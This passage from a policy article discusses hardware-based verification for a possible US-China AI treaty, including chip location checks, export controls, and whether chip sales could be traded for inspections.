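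The comparison has limits. A satellite can see a missile silo, and bomb-grade uranium differs physically from power-station fuel. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that an inspector walking through a data centre would find no such trace of a forbidden computation. Because AI has no ready equivalent of the spy satellite, the case for building verification equipment early is stronger than it was for missiles. The sensible compromise is to start now on parts that almost any treaty would need, such as chip registers, tamper-proof cases and traffic recorders, and to build equipment for a particular rule only once negotiators have chosen that rule.

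### Would export-control features help a treaty?

A US law requiring location checks would put some of those parts in place, since chipmakers would have to maintain secure identity keys and lists of chips. Officials would also learn how often compliant chips fail a check, which negotiators would need to know before agreeing to treat a failure as cheating.

But the Chip Security Act would require checks only on exported chips, while a treaty would have to cover American data centres too. Washington or an American company would control those checks, and in 2025 China's internet regulator already cited proposed tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems for any method that relies on features inside the chip. American officials, in turn, would be unlikely to accept records signed by a Huawei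 chip.

The harm depends on the feature. China might later accept a location check that anyone can read about and test, especially if a neutral body ran the servers. Remote disabling would be much harder to reuse, because it would let one party punish the other without proving a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats trust between countries as a condition that engineering alone cannot meet. Secret features would do the most damage, since finding even one would give Beijing good reason to reject every later design.

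### Could the talks trade the controls away?

The administration has bargained with chips before. In July 2025, two cabinet members described renewed sales of the H20 chip as part of a deal for Chinese rare earths. There is still a risk that it will do so again, because the same officials handle both trade and AI. Before the September 2026 summit, Bessent discussed both with Chinese officials in a single meeting, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

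Trading chips for inspections could be a reasonable bargain. Shavit suggested in 2023 that if the United States and China agreed on permitted uses and could verify them, they might prevent or reverse some export controls. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how customers use chips could replace bans on whole countries and earn American companies more money. Neither idea would work yet because the methods for checking use are not secure enough, so in a deal made in the next year or two, the United States would supply chips in return for promises it could not reliably verify.

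So far the White House has not made that trade. It announced its limits on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He also said China had ordered few of them, so offering more would gain Washington little. Chinese developers have complained about losing access to rented Blackwell chips, which suggests they would value those much more.

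Trump and Xi's next chance to negotiate is in December, when they expect to meet again, in Miami, before the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If Congress passes the defence bill with the AI OVERWATCH Act in it, Trump will be unable to offer China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, even in return for inspections.
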